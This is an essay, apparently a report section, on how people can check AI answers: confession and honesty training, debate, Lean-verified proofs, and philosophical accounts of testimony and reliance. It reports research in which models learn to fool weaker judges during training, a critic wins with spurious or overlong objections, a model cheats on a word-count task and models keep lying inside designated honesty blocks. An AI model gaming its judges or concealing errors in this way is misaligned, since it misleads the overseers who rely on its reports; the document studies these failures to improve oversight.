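Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic carried out the November 2025 comparison, thinks self-report training can make models more honest in new situations, but only if it includes cases where they would otherwise lie. Teaching a model to answer that elephants are larger than mice can't make it more honest, because it already gives that answer. The experiment with 770 examples supports this view. In it, researchers also trained the model to give false first answers half of the time. When they left that part out, learning to admit errors had almost no effect on the model's results in later tests, apparently because it had already been admitting its errors every time.

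The source of the false answers may matter as well. *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on* compares versions of GPT-4.1 trained to report on their own false answers with versions trained to report on false answers from elsewhere, using the same questions for both. Honesty generalized better when the false answers came from elsewhere.

Marks is less convinced that a separate place for honest statements helps. His group trained models to tell the truth inside a marked block of text, hoping they would be truthful there even about things they lied about elsewhere. The models repeated their lies inside the block. None of these attempts worked better than training the assistant to be more honest in general and then asking for an honest reply.

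Marks also doubts that OpenAI's results show an increase in honesty. The tests gave GPT-5 Thinking reasons to misbehave but no obvious reason to hide it afterwards, and the model confessed quite well even without the training. When OpenAI's researchers examined the original model's inaccurate confessions, they found no case of deliberate omission. If the model wasn't hiding anything, the training had no dishonesty to correct, so he suspects the training made the confessions more thorough instead.

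OpenAI's researchers accept that this may be part of the explanation but think honesty may have improved too. They point to the word-count experiment, in which the model learned to cheat and to admit it at the same time. They expect that the confessions would not have improved without the confession reward, while Marks thinks a model that learns to cheat may get better at reporting it anyway. Nobody had compared training with and without the reward. A more direct test would start with a model that lies in its confessions and measure whether training makes it stop.

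### Errors that a confession misses

A model cannot confess an error it hasn't noticed. If it gets someone's birthday wrong but believes the date is right, it will honestly report in its confession that the answer is correct. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't recognised. Confessions should therefore be better at exposing deliberate shortcuts than at catching hallucinations, which are a more common problem for people who use chatbots to look things up.

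The fixed format has the model check its answer against a list of objectives, so the confession may also leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The model's written reasoning might reveal such a problem by accident. Barak and colleagues tested how well another model could detect influences on an answer, such as a hint in the prompt. That model often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning. But confessions are meant to report wrongdoing, and these tests weren't designed around it. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning, so they could remain useful if future models reason in a form that people can't read.

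Finally, a model confesses only after it has answered or acted. A company could hold back an answer until it has checked the confession, but this doesn't help when an AI agent has already acted by the time it confesses. If an agent admits that it deleted the wrong files, the owner learns what happened but may not get the files back.

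## Checking answers that people cannot judge for themselves

Training on human judgement rewards whatever convinces the judge, so it becomes less reliable when the model can draw on knowledge the judge lacks. If judges find tidy wrong solutions more convincing than correct but difficult ones, training will make the wrong ones more common.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind produced this failure in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging whether each solution was correct. They had the true answers but used them only to measure the results. As training continued, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. The model learned to fool an even weaker judge sooner. A developer without the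 true answers would see only the rising approval and conclude that the model was still improving.

Evans and colleagues compare people evaluating a more knowledgeable AI system to a hunter-gatherer who hears that birds evolved from dinosaurs. If evaluators reject everything they can't confirm, they can't learn anything new from the system, but if they defer to it, it can lie freely. A model trained to be truthful about things people can check might stay truthful about everything else, but Evans and colleagues think this is very unclear.

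### Follow-up questions

Someone who can't judge an answer may still learn something from the answers to related questions. Evans and colleagues call this *truthfulness amplification*. The customer in the hat shop could ask the assistant whether he would change his mind about the hat if he researched it for a day. If auditors regularly published verdicts on whether conversations were misleading, he could ask whether they would call this one misleading. He could also ask whether the assistant chose its words to persuade him, or whether it has told him everything it knows about the hat. Answers about the assistant itself are harder to check, because nobody can yet reliably determine its reasons.

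These questions are useful against an assistant that misleads people without stating falsehoods, since it must either admit what it left out or refuse to answer, which is suspicious. They don't work on an assistant that would lie again to protect its first lie. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest testing for this with software that questions a system about each falsehood it stated and checks that it concedes when shown contrary evidence.

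Follow-up questions can also expose honest mistakes, which confessions miss. Suppose someone asks a medical model whether two drugs are safe together, and the model is right about such questions 80% of the time. The person then asks how the body breaks down each drug, what the leaflets warn against, and so on. Assume that each follow-up answer fits the first answer 90% of the time if the first answer is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. Each answer that fits then multiplies the odds that the first answer is right by 0.9/0.3, or 3. After *n* such answers,

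$$\text{odds of being right} = \frac{0.8}{0.2}\times 3^{\,n}$$

Three consistent answers raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 108 to 1, which is a probability of 99.1%.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so that each new question is another chance to expose one. But all the model's answers may depend on a single mistake about how the liver processes one of the drugs. They will then be as consistent with each other as true answers would be, so their agreement is no evidence that they are true. The table shows how confident the person should be if none, half or all of the model's wrong first answers come from a shared error like this.

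| Consistent follow-up answers | No errors shared | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 92.3% | 85.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 80% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 88.9% | 80% |

In the middle case, 80 of every 100 first answers are right, 10 are wrong in a way that questioning can expose, and 10 are wrong in a way that it can't. Enough questions will remove the first kind of error and leave 80 right answers for every 10 wrong ones, so confidence can't rise above 89%, however long the person keeps asking.

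Different answers are likely to share an error when it comes from a popular misconception or from one faulty web page. A model may also repeat its first answer because that answer is still in the conversation. Starting a new conversation removes only this last cause. Asking a different company's model may help more, and Evans and colleagues suggest a panel of AI evaluators from separate developers, with different designs and training data. Errors made by only one evaluator would tend to cancel out, but a bias common to all of them would remain.

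### Debate

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to think of the awkward questions, because the opposing model can raise them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models by rewarding the winner.

The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. A false case for taking two drugs together has to hold up wherever the opponent attacks it, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw, which is all the judge has to check. The assumption could be wrong if a liar can make an argument so intricate that the opponent can't find the flaw or get the judge to see it. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem and have designed forms of debate to reduce it.

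*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of the early experiments. In 2022, short debates about a long text didn't help judges. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped in experiments where only the debaters could read the text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge hadn't seen, which is useful but doesn't show that debate exposes bad reasoning.

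Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were members of the public, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. In a comparison condition called *consultancy*, a single model argued for one statement, true or false, and the judge could question it.

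| Method | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped judges, but questioning a single committed advocate did not, which is some evidence against relying on follow-up questions when the model is defending a side. However, the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it. Judges who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgements were that confident.

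Models were less dependable as judges. When the researchers gave them no beliefs in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. All three small open models in the study became less accurate, with Google's Gemma 3 falling from 72% to 48%. This is discouraging because debate is supposed to help weak judges.

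### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. In their version of debate, one model solves a problem, and a critic decides for itself whether the solution is right and argues for its view. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and measured how well the judge recognised right and wrong solutions, giving both equal weight. The last column compares debate with letting the judge hear only from the model that wrote the solution.

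| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | +14.0 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | GPT-OSS, 20 billion | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by working through an input on which the critic said a program failed. The judge then accepted between 7 and 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked less after the critic had spoken, summarising the objection rather than testing it. Five pairs are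 too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a simple test before relying on debate, which is to measure whether the critic spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening argument, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit.

Adding more judges helps only if they don't make the same errors. When Carro and colleagues enlarged panels of model judges from three to seven, accuracy didn't rise significantly under any method. When the judges discussed each debate among themselves, accuracy fell slightly, from 51% to 48%, for panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but rose from 58% to 64% for panels drawn from five different models.

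The same discussions cast doubt on whether truth has the advantage. In the seven-copy panels, judges in the minority abandoned right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones only 8.6% of the time. But in the mixed panels, they abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The judges had received their starting beliefs as instructions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about lying and refutation, but it does show that a false view can win among judges who all have the same weaknesses.

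### Training with an opponent

These experiments used debate to judge finished models. Kenton and colleagues used it during training, which without debate had taught their model to fool the judge. The same model wrote solutions and criticised them. The weaker judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

With the critic, the judge's verdicts and the model's solutions stayed accurate for much longer. The solutions' accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

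The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Even if lies are easy to expose, debate also requires that false accusations be hard to make, and these results suggest they often aren't. Both experiments used mathematics, where researchers could check afterwards who was right. Nobody knows yet whether debate training works as well on questions where researchers can't check.

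### Answers that come with a proof

Some answers don't need a judge who could be persuaded, because anyone can check them by a fixed procedure. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture is, roughly, that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is good enough (*As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

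Almost nobody could judge the written proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" in a message quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Aaronson reported the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. A month later, Moshkovitz gave a three-hour talk on the model's new construction but didn't reach the soundness analysis, a main part of the argument (Aaronson, 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*).

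But OpenAI had also released a version for Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Checking works as follows:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, in which every term has an exact definition.
2. Someone, or some model, writes a proof in the same language.
3. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. It accepts the proof only if all of them do.

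If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and assumptions used (Lee, 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). It does not matter whether the proof's author is honest or competent. The result is just as certain if a model found the proof by guessing millions of times, or if the model has no tendency to tell the truth. Tidy layout and confident wording can sway a human judge but have no effect on the kernel.

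Readers have less to check when a result comes with a Lean proof. In August 2026, OpenAI had published ten earlier results with Lean proofs, in 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. For the Unique Games Conjecture, confirming the match means reading the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, which is far less work than following the proof.

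### What the proof checker cannot check

*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately misstates Goldbach's conjecture to show how a formal statement can go wrong. The conjecture, whose meaning nobody disputes, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal version replaces the exact equality with a subtraction that can't go below zero, which is how Lean subtracts natural numbers. Requiring *p* + *q* − *n* to equal 0 is then weaker than requiring *p* + *q* to equal *n*, though the two look equivalent. Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0, for example, so 3 and 3 count as a valid pair for 20, and likewise for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof is trivial, and it passed all six kernel checks.

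The six checks agreed because they all examined the same misstated theorem. Using several kernels helps protect against a fault in one of them, such as a past bug in Lean that threatened the soundness of its checks. It doesn't protect against an error in the theorem statement they all check.

Smaller mismatches have already occurred. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time in the worst case. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared OpenAI's formal statement with its paper and found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time. The Lean proof therefore supports the disproof of the hypothesis but not the paper's stronger bound.

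Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's paper, instances of the same models that wrote its Lean proof also reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed version. The Lean kernel's result doesn't depend on those reviewers, but the comparison with the printed version does, and if one copy misreads something, other copies may well make the same mistake. A person or another company's model would be a better check on the comparison.

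A correct formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written argument. A model translating a faulty argument may replace it, without any notice of the change, with a different one that the kernel accepts. They also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. A mathematician can still check one short theorem statement, which is all a reader needs to rely on the theorem, but a reader who wants to reuse the written argument also needs to know that the argument itself is correct.

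Many of the October papers have no formal proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematicians' blog post, reports that about 45% have some Lean code and that three papers without it had to be retracted because of a sign error. It recommends testing AI-written Lean code before anyone relies on it, but as of November nobody had applied these tests systematically to OpenAI's release. Warning signs include the keyword "sorry", which lets an author leave a gap in a proof, and an extra axiom that assumes what the proof was meant to establish.

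Some mathematicians object to this kind of reliance. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority because he hasn't convinced himself of them. DeMillo and Lipton argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that a theorem earns belief when people read it, criticise it and use it, and that hundreds of unreadable papers will exhaust the attention this requires.

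Friedman is right that most readers will take somebody's word that the kernel ran and that the Lean statement matches the theorem. But those are narrow claims that many people can check independently, so they are safer to accept than an author's assurance that a long proof is correct. DeMillo and Lipton's complaint is mainly about understanding, and the Lean proof does little to explain why the theorem is true, although people who only need it to be true can rely on the proof. The kernel also doesn't check whether a result is useful. Szeider calculates that the algorithm behind OpenAI's strongest bound does no more than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

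### Which questions allow such checks

This approach suits questions whose correct answers can come with evidence that is much easier to check than the answers were to find. Mathematics is the clearest example, but some everyday questions also qualify.

| Question | What a person can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | Run the formal proof | Whether the formal statement says what was meant |
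| What are two factors of this large number? | Multiply them | Nothing |
| Does this program work? | Run it on test cases | Inputs that the tests leave out |
| Is there a flight under £100? | Open the booking page | Extra charges |
| Is this the cheapest flight? | Look for a cheaper one | Flights that nobody found |
| Are these drugs safe for this patient? | Read the cited trials | Whether the trials apply to her |
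| Would a higher minimum wage cost jobs here? | Check the figures and surveys | How to weigh conflicting studies |

An assistant can prove that it found a cheap flight by linking to it. It has no equally simple way to prove that it didn't overlook a cheaper one, or hide one that earns the shop less, because showing that nothing better exists usually requires a complete search.

Nobody can check today whether a forecast of rain for a particular day next month is right, but a person can compare a few hundred of the forecaster's past forecasts with the weather that followed. This comparison tests the forecaster's calibration rather than the single answer, and it works only if the new question resembles the old ones.

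Parts of a question may allow such a check even when the whole question does not. Evans and colleagues suggest that on a contested subject such as the minimum wage, a system could act like a knowledgeable journalist whom anyone can question, and stick to claims that are easy to verify, such as what surveys of economists have found. It could still choose its evidence selectively, so the person would need to ask what it had left out. Follow-up questions and debate are most useful for finding such omissions, because an opponent can produce the missing survey and the judge can look it up. They help much less when the dispute is over how much weight each survey deserves, because the judge cannot look that up.

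## When relying on an AI answer is justified

Checking an answer takes time, so anyone who uses AI regularly has to decide when to skip checking. *Reliance* means acting on an answer without checking it. It is justified if the person has good enough reason to do so, given the evidence and how bad an error would be. Philosophers have long studied the same problem between people under the name *testimony*, which covers whatever people learn because somebody tells them.

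### Whether a speaker's word is enough

Suppose a stranger tells a football fan that her team won last night. She has no reason to doubt him, but she doesn't know whether he usually tells the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main views about whether she may believe him. *Reductionists*, who trace their view to David Hume, think she needs positive reasons to consider him reliable, ultimately based on something other than people's word. *Non-reductionists*, who trace theirs to Thomas Reid, think she may believe him unless she has evidence that he is wrong or unreliable.

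Both views have awkward consequences. A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to check her parents' reliability, so strict reductionism implies that she isn't justified in believing them. The same goes for a traveller who asks a stranger the way to his hotel. Non-reductionism seems to imply that people are justified in believing any anonymous blogger. In an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but it would be irrational to believe it, because she has no idea whether aliens tell the truth.

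A first-time chatbot user is in a similar position to the finder of the notebook, because both are reading fluent English from an unfamiliar kind of source. Reid defended believing others by default partly on the ground that humans naturally tend to tell the truth. Language models acquire their tendencies from predicting text and earning rewards, so his reason doesn't apply to them directly, though it might apply indirectly because much of the training text consists of things people told one another. But *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits the products of testimony without the standing of a person who testifies. On this view, the human origin of the text supports a model's answers only if corrections that track the facts survive training. The paper predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than details such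 as who made a claim and what counts against it.

Reductionism extends to AI more easily, because people can require evidence that a thermometer is reliable, just as they can for a witness. The objection about children also has less force, since adults can test a model or read the results of other people's tests. But someone who reads a test result is taking the testers' word for it, and strict reductionism would require evidence that the testers are reliable too. A mixed position avoids this problem by letting people believe the testers by default, as non-reductionists allow, while requiring evidence about the model.

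The choice between the theories matters less in practice than it seems. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He may have a default right to believe the descriptions, but he loses it when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Someone who knows that chatbots confidently state falsehoods similarly loses the default right to believe them, at least on subjects where such errors are common. Even a non-reductionist then needs evidence that the answer is likely to be right.

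### Informants, instruments and trust

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished *informants* from mere *sources of information*. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) uses a thermometer as an example of a source. People check whether it is calibrated but not whether it is honest, and they don't argue with it. An informant tells people things, so they can ask whether she is sincere, challenge her and accept her corrections. The same person can play both roles. A doctor who notices a patient's slurred speech uses the patient as a source of information, and if he asks what she has taken, he treats her as an informant.

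Trust differs from reliance. In an example from The Conversation, someone goes on holiday and leaves prizewinning tulips in the care of a friend or an automatic sprinkler. The owner can rightly feel betrayed if the friend carelessly lets them die, but only disappointed if the sprinkler fails. People can also rely on someone they don't trust. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. The client has good reason to rely on the adviser's work, but not to trust him.

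Many philosophers deny that a machine can testify. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds that this view assumes a testifier must intend to convey something, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be something people can trust. Freiman considers these assumptions too centred on humans and proposes a separate category, *AI-testimony*, for statements that a machine generates and delivers without direct human involvement and that people perceive as similar to a human's.

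In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) defend the condition about responsibility. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who asserts a claim commits to defending it and acting on it. They argue that a machine can't assert anything, because nobody can hold it responsible for a false claim. They compare AI output to Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from an instrument, but the parrot has made no judgement that it could defend.

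Sparrow and Flenady conclude that AI output can justify a belief only if a human vouches for the output. That person doesn't always need to understand how the machine works. It may be enough that she has a record of sound judgement and has seen the machine give reliable results over time.

On the other side, Petruzella points out that people already treat chatbots as informants. They argue with the answers, take retractions seriously and get frustrated by evasions. He mainly objects that people do this for factual statements but dismiss whatever a chatbot outputs about its own inner states. But people's habits may be mistaken. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The paper treats this as evidence of how people think about AI,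 which is a separate question from whether AI can take part in a relationship of trust.

A better reason to take AI output seriously is that people can learn from speakers who don't believe what they say. In another of Lackey's examples, a creationist teaches her pupils accurately about evolution because it is her job, and they seem to gain knowledge from her.

A speaker's acceptance of responsibility may also add little to the listener's evidence. The *assurance* theory of testimony holds that this acceptance helps justify the listener's belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard objection. Suppose a friend tells someone that the ice cream shop is open, and an eavesdropper with the same background knowledge overhears. The friend has guaranteed nothing to the eavesdropper, yet the eavesdropper's belief seems just as well founded.

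*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) separates what a speaker must do from what a listener needs for justified belief. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* distinguishes changing the concept of testimony to include AI from merely modelling AI as a testifier. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the same evidence of reliability under either approach. Whether the answer counts as testimony matters more if it turns out to be wrong and someone has to take responsibility for the harm.

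### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how novices can choose between two experts who disagree when they can't judge the question themselves. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. Someone whose chatbot contradicts their doctor, or another chatbot, has the same problem.

A chatbot will supply arguments on request, but a novice often can't tell whether the premises are true. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from how a debate goes, because an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who can't. Quick, smooth replies are a poor guide to expertise, since coaching can produce them. They are even less useful for judging a language model, whose wrong answers tend to be as fluent as its right ones. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites research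 showing that explanations make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources they can check help them tell the difference.

Agreement is also easy to get, since anyone can ask five chatbots the same question. As with consistent answers to follow-up questions, it is worth little if the sources share their errors. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand of them add nothing to his word. In general, when a second source agrees with the first, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by

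$$\frac{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first is right})}{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first is wrong})}$$

For the guru's followers, both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. The odds also don't change for a source that repeats 80% of the guru's claims, as long as it is equally likely to repeat true and false ones.

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time on some subject, and a second chatbot agrees with 95% of its right answers. If the second also agrees with 60% of the wrong ones, because both learned from the same web pages, its agreement raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to only 86%. If it agrees with just 5% of the wrong ones, the probability rises to 99%. Agreement from a source that got its information independently is therefore stronger evidence than agreement from another chatbot with similar training.

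Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because existing experts award them to people who have mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The closest equivalent for AI is a good result on an independent test. Users of well-known models can find many such results, but each covers only the kinds of question the testers asked. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) adds that nobody holds AI to the professional standards that doctors and lawyers have to meet, and criticises AI companies for marketing their products as authoritative while disclaiming responsibility for errors.

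Users have less evidence about the interests that might bias a chatbot's answers. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot user can usually find out which company runs it and whether it sells anything, but rarely what the developer rewarded in training. Goldman also warns about biases that affect a whole field, because a second opinion from the same field won't expose them. Every commercial chatbot's developer has a reason to please customers, so comparing chatbots may not reveal flattery.

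Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for judging experts. A novice can use them because some claims that only experts can judge today will later be easy for anyone to judge. It takes an astronomer to predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in the next century, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. A patient can also see whether a treatment works without knowing why.

AI users can check track records more easily than most people who consult human experts. A juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right, whereas a tester can ask a model and its competitors thousands of questions with known answers. But the results apply only to the version tested. Goldman reasons that proven experts probably pass their abilities on to the people they train. Abilities pass less reliably from one version of a model to the next. In the experiments on political persuasion,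 for example, a later version of GPT-4o made less accurate claims than an earlier one.

A user's own experience is a weaker kind of record. A user who is given the wrong flight time will find out at the airport, but may never learn that a chatbot gave the wrong date for a battle. Undiscovered errors like this make a chatbot seem more reliable than it is.

### Weighing an error against a check

These kinds of evidence can give a rough probability that an answer is right. How high it needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs *L*, and that a check costs *c* and always reveals the right answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, relying on it costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while checking always costs *c*. Relying without checking is therefore cheaper when

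$$(1-p)L < c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose someone wants to mention a film's release date in conversation. She would pay £1 to avoid the slight embarrassment of a mistake, and looking it up would take 20p worth of her time. Someone else wants to know how much of a medicine to take. He would pay £10,000 to avoid the harm from a wrong dose, and calling a pharmacist would take £5 worth of his time. These figures are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic.

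| | Film date | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error (*L*) | £1 | £10,000 |
| Cost of a check (*c*) | 20p | £5 |
| Rely only if the chance of being right exceeds | 80% | 99.95% |
| Average cost of relying if 90% of such answers are right | 10p | £1,000 |
| Average cost of relying if 99% of such answers are right | 1p | £100 |

A 90% chance that the AI is right is enough to justify relying on it for the film date. For the dose, even a 99% chance is far too low, because errors would cost £100 on average, while relying on the answer saves only a £5 phone call.

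The threshold for relying on an answer without checking it rises as checking gets easier. If looking up the dose in the leaflet in the box takes 50p worth of time, the threshold rises to 99.995%. A chatbot that links to the right page of the leaflet therefore makes skipping the check harder to justify.

Real checks also miss errors. If a check catches only a share *r* of them, it saves *r*(1 − *p*)*L* on average, and the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*rL*). A poor check is less worth making, so one that catches half of the errors lowers the threshold for the film date from 80% to 60%.

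When no check is available, the alternative to relying on an answer is to do without it. If doing without it is worse than having the right answer by an amount *b*, then *b* replaces *c* in the rule. The correctness threshold for tests is one example, where doing without the answer means abstaining.

### Which probability to use

The rule needs the probability that this particular answer is right. An overall benchmark score can be badly misleading, as in this imaginary test of 1,000 questions about medicines:

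| Subject | Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common drugs | High | 700 | 693 (99%) |
| Common drugs | Low | 100 | 83 (83%) |
| Rare drugs | High | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Rare drugs | Low | 100 | 44 (44%) |
| All | | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |

Suppose a person goes by the overall score of 90%. If her threshold is 85%, she will rely on all 1,000 answers, including 300 she should have checked. If her threshold is 95%, she will check all 1,000, although she could have relied on 700. Stated confidence isn't enough by itself either, because high-confidence answers are 99% accurate for common drugs but only 80% accurate for rare ones.

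The narrower the group of similar questions, the fewer past answers there are to judge by. If a model has answered 100 questions about rare drugs without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would answer all 100 correctly about 5% of the time. By the same standard, showing that the model meets the 99.95% threshold for the drug dose would take about 6,000 similar questions answered without an error. Few subjects have tests that large, so a person with a high-stakes question should normally check the answer if she can, however good the model is.

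### Conditions for reliance and objections to them

A person is therefore justified in relying on an AI answer without checking it if three conditions hold:

- She has evidence of how often the model is right on similar questions at a similar stated confidence.
- That probability exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*.
- Nothing suggests that this answer is less likely to be right than others of its kind, as a conflict with a good source would, or a seller's interest in the reply.

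A general impression of the model's record is often enough to justify relying on it for a film's release date, but relying on it for a drug dose would require much better evidence than most users can get.

Pritchard argues that a trustworthy source must be both likely to be right and *safe*, meaning that it couldn't easily have been wrong. A parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump is unsafe. Someone who believes that her lottery ticket has lost only because the odds were long is almost certainly right, but in Pritchard's view she doesn't know it. She could know by reading the result in a respected newspaper. He considers generative AI unsafe because, even if it is usually right, it can easily produce falsehoods in surprising ways. He concludes that people can't gain knowledge by trusting it, but they can by using it and checking its answers.

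Pritchard supports the lottery example by imagining that someone tears up another person's ticket because the odds of winning are so low. This is also wrong under the rule, because if the ticket has a one in 10 million chance of winning £5 million, tearing it up costs its owner 50p on average, while checking the result might take 10p worth of time. The rule is also about when to act, which doesn't always require knowledge, as when people sensibly take an umbrella because the chance of rain is 60%.

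Pritchard's concern about fragility still matters, because something that barely works may fail when conditions change slightly. If a small change of wording can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one, a user can infer little from its test record about whether it will answer her own version of the question correctly. Testers can reduce this problem by asking each question in several wordings.

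The rule also undervalues checking, because each check gives the person evidence about the model as well as the answer, and she can use that evidence later. If she never checks, she may not discover that the model is worse on her kind of question than its published results suggest. She should therefore check some answers that the rule would let her accept, especially when she starts using a model for a new subject.

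Finally, the person who saves time by relying on an answer may not be the one who suffers if it is wrong. A doctor who skips a check saves time, but her patient may take the wrong dose, so *L* has to include the patient's loss. Even then, the calculation doesn't settle whether she is entitled to rely on the machine on the patient's behalf. Sparrow and Flenady argue that she is vouching for its output and remains responsible for it, and that she can't justify relying on it by saying "the machine said so". They think the wider community decides who may vouch for a machine, and can withdraw that permission if it proves to have been a mistake.

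## What human brokers and advisers show about reliable advice

People relied on experts they couldn't check long before AI existed. A saver who asks how to invest her pension usually can't tell good advice from bad, and she may not find out for thirty years. She relies instead on whatever gives the adviser a reason to advise her well, such as a legal duty, a fee that doesn't depend on the answer, a reputation to protect or the threat of a lawsuit. Financial advice in the United States is a good test of these incentives because advisers' disciplinary records are public.

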